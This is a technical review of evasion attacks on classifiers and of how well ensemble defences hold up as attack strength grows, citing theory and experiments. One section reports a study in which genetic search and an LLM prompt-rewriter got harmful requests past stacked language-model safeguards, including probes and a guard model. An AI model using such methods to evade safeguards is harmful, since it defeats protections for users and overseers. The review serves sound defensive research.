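# Robustness of ensemble defences against evasion attacks of unknown strength

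## What are evasion attacks, ensemble defences and attack strength?

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. The textbook example is a photograph that a neural network mislabels after an attacker adds noise too faint for people to notice. An ensemble defence combines the answers of several models, in the hope that noise computed against one model will not fool too many of the others. How well this works depends on the attacker's strength, which the defender rarely knows in advance.

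*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on evasion attacks to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear email filters by changing a few words and keeping the message readable. Ten years later, researchers found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise objects in images. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate problem.

### Small changes to an input

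A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and produces one score for each possible class. These scores are the logits, written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(j) = exp z(j) / Σₖ exp z(k)

The classifier predicts the class to which it assigns the highest probability. The loss, L, measures how wrong the prediction is. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, y. The loss is about 0.01 when this probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss. The attacker instead changes the input to increase the loss, without changing the weights.

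An adversarial input is x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is a small change that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm δ may have.

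The most common budget in this literature is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the classifier receives them divided by 255. The attacker may therefore change every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by the full 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. A budget of 0.5 allows a change of half the range in one colour value, or a little over 2 levels in all 3,072.

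In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why changing each input number by only 3% can change the answer. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by ε·m·n, where n is the count of input numbers and m the average size of a weight. With 3,072 numbers, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255 (about 3%), the small changes add up to a shift of about 9.6. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

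### How an attacker finds the change

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies that idea in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each number by the whole budget in that direction. This requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on the MNIST handwritten digits with a large budget of 0.25, and an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

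One large step relies on the gradient at the starting point still being right at the far end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any number outside the permitted range back to its edge. In the earlier example, four upward steps of 2 levels take the red value from 120 to 128, the upper edge of its range. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128. Attackers often start from a random point inside the permitted range, and may restart from several such points and keep the best result.

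In fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD, the attacker sets ε and looks for the most damaging change within that budget. In minimum-norm attacks, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that produces any wrong answer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) presents the two families as two ways of handling one trade-off, since a more confident mistake generally takes a bigger change. A fixed-budget attack gives a success rate at one ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, from which one can work out the accuracy at every budget. Biggio and Roli prefer fixed-budget attacks for judging security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works if a larger one is allowed and gives a surer result.

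### Training on attacked inputs

The defence that matters most in what follows is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In practice, training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the defender's problem, the outer minimum. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This takes a lot of computation because every update includes an attack of several steps.

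The effectiveness of adversarial training depends heavily on the inner attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets learned to handle FGSM's narrow set of changes but had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD also protected against other attacks, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training at ε = 8/255.

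### Four ways to combine members

There are four common rules for combining the scores from an ensemble's M members into one answer. Suppose three members classify a picture of a cat. The first gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 0, the second gives 1 and 0, and the third, which the attacker has fooled, gives 0 and 8.

An ensemble that *averages probabilities* applies the softmax to each member's logits and then takes the mean, (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(y | x). *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) defines its ensembles this way. The three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and nearly 0, so the mean is 0.54 and the ensemble answers "cat". A single member can shift this mean by at most 1/M, however confident it is.

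*Averaging logits* means taking the mean of the members' logits and then applying the softmax. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines its members this way, which gives the same answer as adding the logits. In the example, "cat" averages 1 and "dog" averages 2.7, so the answer is "dog". Logits have no upper limit, so one badly fooled member can outweigh all the rest.

*Voting.* Each member names one class and the most popular class wins. "Cat" wins by two votes to one.

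A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each query and returns that member's answer. In the example, it returns "cat" two times in three.

Summing logits and voting give different results in real networks. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) attacked three CIFAR-10 networks, each adversarially trained in a different way, at 8/255. With summed logits, the ensemble kept 51.9% accuracy, which was worse than its best member alone (54.9%). On the images produced by the attack on the summed logits, two members were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the third fell to 48.8% and lowered the ensemble's accuracy. With voting, the same three networks kept 57.4%. Part of that gain could come from weaker attacks, because a vote is all-or-nothing and has no gradient, so PGD cannot attack it directly and Devvrit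 and colleagues had to invent other attacks.

Under any of these rules, an attacker who can see all the members can attack the combination, for example by following the gradient of the averaged output. In the earliest test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and applied FGSM at a budget of 0.25. The ensemble gave little protection, and noise computed against one member also fooled most of the others. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted just one.

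### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. One minus robust accuracy is the adversarial risk, η. An image counts as robust only if no permitted change causes an error, and an image of 3,072 numbers has too many permitted changes to try them all. Random trials are a poor substitute. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have a chance of just under 0.1% of catching a failure.

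Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful change. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and the estimate is loose when the attack is weak. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Adversarial Frontiers* about minimum-norm attacks, which return a distance that is never smaller than the true minimum.

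A defence's accuracy can be much lower under a stronger attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested several published defences with an attack that estimates gradients by trying small random changes to the input, instead of computing them directly. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that had kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers used, fell below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell from 75% to zero.

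The usual cause is gradient masking, where a defence's gradients don't point towards adversarial inputs even though such inputs exist. It can happen by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a simple case. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but it moves the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. They found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

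Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on some form of masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They attribute masking to steps that have no usable gradient, randomness that changes the gradient from one query to the next, and very deep computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. Voting has no usable gradient and a random draw gives a different one each time, so an ensemble that combines its members by either rule can look robust for that reason alone.

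### Three kinds of unknown strength

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. "Attack strength" is a looser term, which papers use in at least three senses. The results that Mądry and colleagues reported for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network help distinguish these senses. Every attack in the table has the same budget, 8/255.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed it | Accuracy |
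|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| FGSM, 1 step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

The last three rows differ in computing effort. Going from one step to twenty lowers the network's accuracy by another ten points. Steps measure effort imperfectly because some attacks do more work per step and others restart many times, so Cinà and colleagues count queries, meaning every forward and backward pass through the model. Increasing the effort can show whether a defence works. Grefenstette and colleagues found that models without adversarial training, including a two-member ensemble, sometimes kept some accuracy against five-step attacks but had close to none left when the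 attack ran longer.

The three rows for seven-step PGD differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and, for an ensemble, every member and the rule that combines them. The 86.0% and 64.2% come from transfer attacks, which the attacker computes on one model and uses on another. Between these extremes, an attacker may know the design but not the weights, or may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. An adaptive attack goes further than a standard white-box attack because the attacker designs it for a particular defence after that defence is fixed.

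The third unknown is the budget itself, which the table holds constant.

Some of these unknowns cause more trouble than others. Robust accuracy is defined by the worst change within ε, regardless of who finds it or how long that takes. The attacker's effort and knowledge therefore affect only how close a given test comes to the true figure. A defender who does not know them can assume the worst, as Carlini and colleagues advise. They see few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, and they follow the old rule in cryptography that a design should stay secure when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random draw for each query, as long as the odds of the draw are public. This standard is cautious. The network in the table would do much better than 45.8% against an attacker who has nothing better than an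 undefended copy.

A defender cannot make such an assumption about the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier or ensemble can do better than guessing. A defender who does not know ε can only measure how quickly accuracy falls as ε grows, which researchers plot as a robustness–perturbation curve.

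## How many models should be needed in theory as the perturbation budget grows?

The number of models needed depends on how easily an attacker with that budget can fool one member, and on how often a change that fools one member also fools others. Two simplified analyses make this precise. One treats the members' failures as independent random events. The other treats the members as linear and calculates how far the attacker must move the input to change half of their predictions. Both are only illustrations, because real networks break their assumptions.

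### Members that fail independently

Suppose a fixed perturbation fools each member with probability p, regardless of what happens to the others. A majority vote of M members, with M odd to avoid ties, fails when at least (M + 1)/2 of them are wrong:

P(vote fails) = Σ C(M, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (M + 1)/2 to M

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of M. If p is 0.3, a vote of five fails 16.3% of the time, about half as often as one member alone. If p is 0.6, the same vote fails 68.3% of the time, which is worse than one member. Extra members help when p is below one half, make no difference at exactly one half and hurt above it. (With ten classes the wrong votes may scatter, so "cat" can sometimes win with two votes out of five. The formula ignores this.)

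Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, shows how fast the vote improves when p is below one half:

P(vote fails) ≤ exp(−2M(½ − p)²)

To push the failure rate down to a target β, it is therefore enough to have M ≥ ln(1/β) / (2(½ − p)²). For a target of 1%, the numbers are:

| Chance of fooling one member (p) | Members needed | Members that are enough by Hoeffding's bound |
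|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 31 | 59 |
| 0.40 | about 130 | 231 |
| 0.45 | about 540 | 923 |
| 0.49 | about 13,500 | 23,027 |
| 0.50 or more | no number | no number |

The perturbation budget ε affects the number of models needed only through p, each member's error rate under attack. A larger ε raises p, and each time the gap between p and one half shrinks by half, the ensemble needs about four times as many members. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was already past the limit of one half at ε = 8/255, where 20-step PGD made it misclassify 54.2% of images. If five such networks failed independently at that rate, their majority vote would be wrong on 57.8%.

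Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a slightly tighter bound in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A Rashomon set is the collection of models of one type that perform nearly as well as the best of that type. If a perturbation fools each of M such models independently, with probability at most p < ½, the vote's failure rate is at most (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴹ. At p = 0.3, this guarantees the 1% target with 53 members instead of 59.

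### An attacker who picks the perturbation

All of this assumes that the attacker settles on a perturbation without checking whether it works. If the attacker can try ten unrelated perturbations against the earlier vote of five with p = 0.3, the chance that at least one beats the vote is 83%.

A defender who wants robust accuracy needs the vote to survive every permitted perturbation. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most N times the bound for a single one, so it is enough to have

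M ≥ (ln N + ln(1/β)) / (2(½ − p)²)

At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² altered images. Although the logarithm of that number is only about 8,700, the formula still requires about 109,000 members at p = 0.3. The true requirement would be lower because nearly identical perturbations have nearly identical effects. The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the members stay independent on all these images, including the ones an attacker would look for.

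The same logarithm appears in a result that does not assume independence. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) asked how many times one must run an ordinary, non-robust training procedure to build a robust classifier from the results. Their method, a form of boosting, adds every permitted variant of every training example to the training set, then trains classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the variants that earlier ones got wrong. After enough rounds, for each variant, at least five-ninths of the classifiers are right, so the majority vote stays correct under any permitted change to a training example.

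The number of training runs grows at most with the square of ln N, and Montasser and colleagues proved that some problems need at least on the order of ln N. The final ensemble can be much smaller, because a random subset of the classifiers keeps the guarantee and the size of that subset does not depend on N. A larger budget therefore means more training but not necessarily a larger ensemble. The theorem assumes that the class of classifiers being learned contains a perfectly robust one. Since nobody can list 17³⁰⁷² variants of an image, the theorem shows what is possible in principle but does not give a practical way to train image classifiers.

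### Correlated failures put a floor under the bound

Hsu and colleagues also proved a bound for members whose failures are correlated. If no pair has a correlation above ρ in size, then

P(vote fails) ≤ V / (V + M(½ − p)²), where V = p(1 − p)(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 the bound falls towards zero as M grows. With any positive ρ it levels off at

p(1 − p)ρ / (p(1 − p)ρ + (½ − p)²)

With p = 0.3, this floor is 5% when ρ = 0.01. It rises to 34% when ρ = 0.1, which is more than the 30% failure rate of a single member.

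Hsu and colleagues read the theorem as favourable to diverse ensembles, since a low ρ gives a low floor. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, so a particular ensemble may do much better than the floor, but it can also do as badly. Suppose that an attack fools each member just over half the time on 34% of images and 19.5% of the time on the other 66%, and that the members fail independently on any given image. Over the whole collection, p is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.1, only because some images are harder than others. A majority vote among very many members gets nearly all of the easier images right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, so it fails on about 34% of all images.

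### The cost of flipping half the members

The geometric model replaces chance with distance. Near a given image, let each member have a score that is positive when its answer is right and that changes linearly with the input:

scoreᵢ(x + δ) = m − gᵢ · δ

The vector gᵢ is the direction in which member i's score falls fastest. It has length one, so the margin m is the ℓ2 distance an attacker must move the input to flip that member alone. Let every pair of these vectors have the same cosine, c, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

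The cheapest way to flip k members is to move along the sum of their vectors. A step of t(g₁ + … + gₖ) lowers each of the k scores by t(1 + (k − 1)c), and its length is t√(k(1 + (k − 1)c)). Setting the drop equal to m gives

cost of flipping k members = m · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

A majority vote falls when k reaches (M + 1)/2. If c = 0, the cost is m√((M + 1)/2), so the defender needs M to be greater than 2(ε/m)² − 1. At ε = 2m that means nine members, because with seven the attacker can flip four for exactly 2m. The requirement grows with the square of the budget, and a small positive cosine makes it much worse:

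| Budget | Members needed, c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5m | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 1.9m | 7 | 11 | 55 |
| 2m | 9 | 13 | no number |
| 3m | 19 | 163 | no number |
| 4m | 33 | no number | no number |

When c is positive, the members' vectors share a component, and moving the input along it lowers every score at once. For a large ensemble, flipping every member this way takes a perturbation of about m/√c, or 2m at c = 0.25, and adding more members does not raise that limit. A randomised ensemble degrades more gradually, because flipping k of its M members causes errors on only k/M of queries.

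Averaging the linear scores instead of voting raises the perturbation the attacker needs to m√(M/(1 + (M − 1)c)), because the attacker has to bring down the total score and not just flip half the members' votes. Five members are then enough at ε = 2m and c = 0. The limit for large ensembles is still m/√c. This advantage also depends on all members' scores being on the same scale.

Real members also differ in their margins. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, found in their own linear analysis that robustness depends on the size of the ensemble, the diversity of the gradient directions and the balance between members. Balance matters in a majority vote because the attacker only has to flip the weakest majority. If three of five perpendicular members have a margin of 1 and the other two have a margin of 3, a perturbation of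 size √3 flips the three weak ones, the same size that would be needed if all five had a margin of 1.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) gives −1 as the ideal cosine between two models' gradients and describes a training penalty that pushes gradients apart. Defeating three members with pairwise cosines of −0.5 would take a perturbation of size 2m, the same as for seven perpendicular members. But M vectors cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/(M − 1), so the benefit shrinks as the ensemble grows. Negative cosines are also hard to combine with accuracy. The gradients of those three members add up to zero, so if the members were linear everywhere, their total score would be the same for every image.

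*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a related condition, that no perturbation should lower every member's confidence at once. Members with perpendicular gradients fail this condition, because a step along the sum of their gradients lowers the confidence of all of them. An ensemble that decides by vote can be fooled even if it meets the condition, since the attacker needs to fool only half the members. How large a perturbation the attacker needs is a better guide than whether one direction lowers every member's confidence.

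### Separate pixels do not help under ℓ∞

One way to get a cosine of zero is to give each member its own part of the image. For example, three linear members could each take 1,024 of the 3,072 colour values, with every weight 1/32 in size. If a member's margin is 1, changing each of its values by 1/32, just under 8/255, flips its decision.

The ℓ2 length of that change is 1, and changing all three blocks gives a length of √3, which matches the formula for k = 3. Under an ℓ∞ budget, however, the attacker can change all three blocks by 1/32 and the largest change is still 1/32. Flipping three members therefore requires the same ℓ∞ budget as flipping one, and so would flipping 300 members if each depended on a separate block of 1,024 values.

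Under ℓ∞, which most image benchmarks use, combining members makes the attack harder only where they read the same values and fooling them requires opposite changes. Suppose two members read the same 1,024 values with weights of ±1/32 and agree in sign on exactly half of them. Their cosine is again zero, but the attacker can make progress against both only on the half where they agree, and needs a change of 1/16, twice as much. A cosine of zero can therefore mean either no benefit or a doubling of the required change. *TREND* (2020) describes an attack that uses the same idea, moving only in directions where the gradients of all members agree.

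Even when attacks on one ensemble member fail to transfer to another, a joint attack may fool both. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, built such a case by adding an artificial pattern to two central pixels of handwritten 3s and 7s. A linear model could not use the pattern, while a quadratic model relied on it. Each model was easy to attack, and neither attack worked on the other model, but adding the two perturbations together fooled both.

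### Do real networks share adversarial directions?

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. They first proved that a linear model with margin m has about (ε/m)² mutually perpendicular perturbations of length ε that change its prediction. There are about four when the budget ε is twice the margin and 25 when it is five times the margin. A larger budget therefore lets an attack succeed in more directions against each member, so two members are more likely to share some.

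They then looked for such directions in pairs of networks trained on MNIST digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 5. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the network they attacked, and 25 of these also fooled the other. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the other 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, though random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

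The networks' decision boundaries also lay at similar distances. In the direction of an attack on one network, the average distance to its boundary was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and another undefended network's was 0.32. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had adversarial training. If the second boundary always lies farther out and the margins are equal, a gap of 0.32 corresponds roughly to a cosine of about 0.84. An ensemble of linear models with that cosine could not protect beyond 1.1 times the margin, however many members it had.

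An attacker may not need access to any member of the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s by a fixed ℓ2 distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This shift cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98% to 39%, a quadratic model from 99% to 51% and a fully connected network from 99% to 43%. A convolutional network was still 76% accurate. In their tests, every linear or quadratic model that did not follow this difference had low accuracy, so simple models appear unable to do this task accurately without some overlap in their vulnerabilities.

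These networks are small and the task is easy, and newer results are more mixed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that two models' similarity in adversarial sensitivity was consistently positive when both had adversarial training and near zero otherwise. Ordinary PGD transferred between adversarially trained models about as well as an attack designed for transfer. One explanation, from *Defense That Attacks* (2025), is that adversarially trained models come to rely on the same meaningful regions of an image.

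If this pattern is general, the defender has to trade larger margins against lower cosines. Undefended members may have a cosine near zero, but their margins are small. If ε is ten times m, the defender needs 201 perpendicular members under the linear model. Adversarial training raises m but also appears to raise c, which would lower the limit of m/√c as a multiple of m.

Correlations in the training data, which are common in natural images, may determine much of the overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies models that represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. Attacks transferred between models trained from different random seeds 98% of the time when the correlations led the models towards the same arrangement of features, 33% when the correlations held only between pairs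 of features, and 5% when there were no correlations.

The overlap between two models also depends on the attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), sharing a backbone network mattered more for transfer under one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more under another. A cosine measured under one attack may therefore understate the overlap under another.

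Joint attacks get harder in some cases as models are added. Hsu and colleagues searched exhaustively for inputs that would fool up to ten diverse decision trees at once, on small samples from six tabular datasets. As they added trees, the attacks did less damage to the best, average and worst tree. They also attacked ten image models that share one frozen backbone, using PGD at 8/255 on one model at a time. The attacked model's accuracy fell from 97% to 44%, and the average accuracy of the other nine fell from 97% to 62%, even though the attack did not target them. They did not report a joint attack on all ten image models.

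### Dependence between language-model safeguards

Developers often put several safeguards around a language model, such as a filter on the prompt and a second model that checks for harmful requests. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them, not just a majority. If the safeguards failed independently, the attack's success rate would be the product of their failure rates, and each added safeguard would lower it, even one that failed more than half the time.

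Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested that assumption. For two safeguards that an attack gets past with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that the same input passes both is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. They distinguish three things that one could measure: whether the same harmful requests succeed when the attacker optimises against each safeguard separately, whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards, and how often an attacker beats the assembled system. None of these determines the others.

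Their main experiment tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, using a genetic search to find prompts for 100 harmful requests. Six of the safeguards did little, letting through between 65% and 75% of attacks, compared with 74% when there was no safeguard. The seventh, a guard model, is a separate network that classifies prompts and responses, and it let through 3%.

Among the fifteen pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so it is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it appears. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times on the undefended model, the runs correlated with each other at 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishably above that level. Adjusting for the differences between requests removed 71% of the average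 correlation. Harder images had the same effect in the correlated vote.

Testing the safeguards on identical prompts gave another misleading result. Two of them had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts.

The results for the assembled system matter most to a defender. Two of the safeguards are probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Attacks on each probe separately succeeded 73% and 75% of the time. If the probes failed independently, attacks would get past both 55% of the time, and accounting for their measured correlation of 0.65 raises that prediction to 67%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the two together, 75% of attempts succeeded, so the second probe added nothing. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, multiplying the individual rates predicts 14% success. Counting only the requests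 that had beaten every safeguard separately gives 47%, and the joint attack reached 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so the other five reduced the attack success rate by only about 7 points.

The same pattern held on a second model, Llama-2, where the six-layer system let through 6.3% rather than the predicted 1.3%. Both are small models from 2023, and the study cannot show how safeguards on current systems would compare.

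Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna experiment, replacing the genetic search with a language model that rewrote its own prompts on about a thirtieth of the search budget. The language model did worse than the genetic search against the six weak safeguards, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search.

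## Can many weak defences add up to a strong one?

Combining safeguards added little protection in those language-model tests, and researchers had found much the same with image classifiers nine years earlier. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether defences that an attacker can beat one at a time become hard to beat together, and they beat all three combinations they tried.

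### Three combinations against an informed attacker

The first combination, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a copy smoothed by a median filter. If the three sets of probabilities differ too much, the system rejects the picture as an attack. The two copies should complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system's designers reported 99.74% accuracy at telling attacked pictures from clean ones, but their attacks took no account of the defence.

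He and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of it. Their attack searches for the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that gets a wrong answer past the system. Reducing the colours is a rounding step with no usable gradient, so they followed the gradients of the other two branches and checked after each step whether the result also worked on the colour-reduced copy. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. These are the average changes it needed:

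| What the attacker had to beat | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the rejection rule | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the attacker had to change pictures 23% more to fool the combination than to fool colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination appeared to require smaller changes than colour reduction alone. This is odd, because a picture that gets past the combined system should nearly always get past colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked.

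The second combination came from Abbasi and Gagné. For MNIST it has 21 networks: a generalist that knows all ten digits and 20 specialists that each know only some of them. If the networks disagree, the system treats the image as suspect. To attack it, Warren He and colleagues optimised against the summed losses of all the networks able to output a chosen wrong digit. For every image, they found a change that made all those networks agree on the wrong digit. The average change was 2.50, which is 81% larger than the change needed to fool a single network.

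That 1.81-fold increase is small for so many networks. In Abbasi and Gagné's setup, each digit is a possible output of 11 specialists. In the linear model of the previous section, fooling 11 perpendicular members takes 3.3 times the change that fools one. A factor of 1.81 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.24 between members, and at that cosine no number of members could much more than double the change an attacker needs. The true overlap may be larger, because the single-network figure appears to come from attacks that accepted any wrong digit, which is easier than reaching a particular one.

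The third combination used three detectors that were not designed to work together, and rejected a CIFAR-10 image if any of them flagged it. Two were networks trained to recognise adversarial images. The third checked whether the classifier's internal representation of an image was close to those of normal images. Evading all three raised the average ℓ2 size of the change from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still only about a tenth of the size of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value.

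He and colleagues also attacked each detector separately and tested the resulting images on the other two. Images that fooled one of the trained detectors also fooled the other about half the time, and they fooled the third detector 92% to 96% of the time. The third detector therefore added almost no protection against an attacker who had already fooled either of the others.

The combinations made attacks harder in most cases, but the attacks had been so easy to begin with that the changes were small. Gagné, who had helped design the specialists, reached a similar view of the field six years later. Philippon and Gagné (2023) write in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

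### The case for dozens of members

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, accepted that small sets of weak defences are easy to get round, so they proposed large, varied ones. Each member of their ensemble alters the picture in one way, such as rotating it, shifting it, removing noise or compressing it, then classifies the result, having been trained on pictures altered in the same way. Adversarial noise depends on exact pixel values, so an alteration may spoil it, and where one alteration fails another may work. They built 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

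Errors under attack mostly fell as the ensemble grew. Meng and colleagues drew between 2 and 14 of the CIFAR-100 members at random, five times for each size. Under one attack, the error rate of the worst draw fell from 50% to 26% as they added members. With four or more members, the ensembles matched or beat a network adversarially trained with PGD in most tests. On CIFAR-100, ensembles that mixed different kinds of alteration usually did much better than those made only of shifts or only of rotations.

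In one test, the attacker changed only the pixels to which the classifier was most sensitive. The adversarially trained network misclassified 50.4% of the attacked images, and more than two-thirds of the ensemble's 22 members did worse individually. Averaging the logits of all 22 reduced the error rate to 34.6%. Taken alone, this result looks like a clear case of weak defences adding up.

But in all of these tests the attacker computed the noise on a separate, undefended network and did not know that a defence existed. This is an odd way to compare a defence with adversarial training, which is meant for attackers who can see the model. Noise from an undefended copy had barely hurt the network of Mądry and colleagues either, so such tests leave out the situation in which most defences fail. The comparison was also weak on CIFAR-100 because Meng and colleagues trained their comparison network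 for a budget of 0.015, about 4/255, and some of the attacks used twice that.

They also tried white-box attacks, and the ensemble did much worse. One of these attacks picks a member that still classifies the image correctly, adds FGSM noise computed against it, checks which members now fail, and repeats with another member. It stops when it has fooled enough members or when the total change reaches a cap on what they call dissimilarity, the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by the ℓ2 norm of the image. With a cap of 0.05, the attack fooled a majority vote of the 22 CIFAR-100 members on 7.4% of images and fooled about one member per image. With a cap of 0.275, it fooled the vote on 71.8% of images and fooled an average of 18 members.

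Meng and colleagues argue that such attacks need a lot of computation and are easy to notice. The second point is partly right. In a picture where every colour value is half the maximum, changing all of them by 8/255 gives a dissimilarity of about 0.06, so the larger cap allows more than four times the usual change. The computation matters less. The strongest attack took 34 seconds per image, 170 times longer than attacking the undefended network, but that would not stop a motivated attacker. One-step FGSM noise is also a crude attack, and a better one would probably succeed more often under the same cap.

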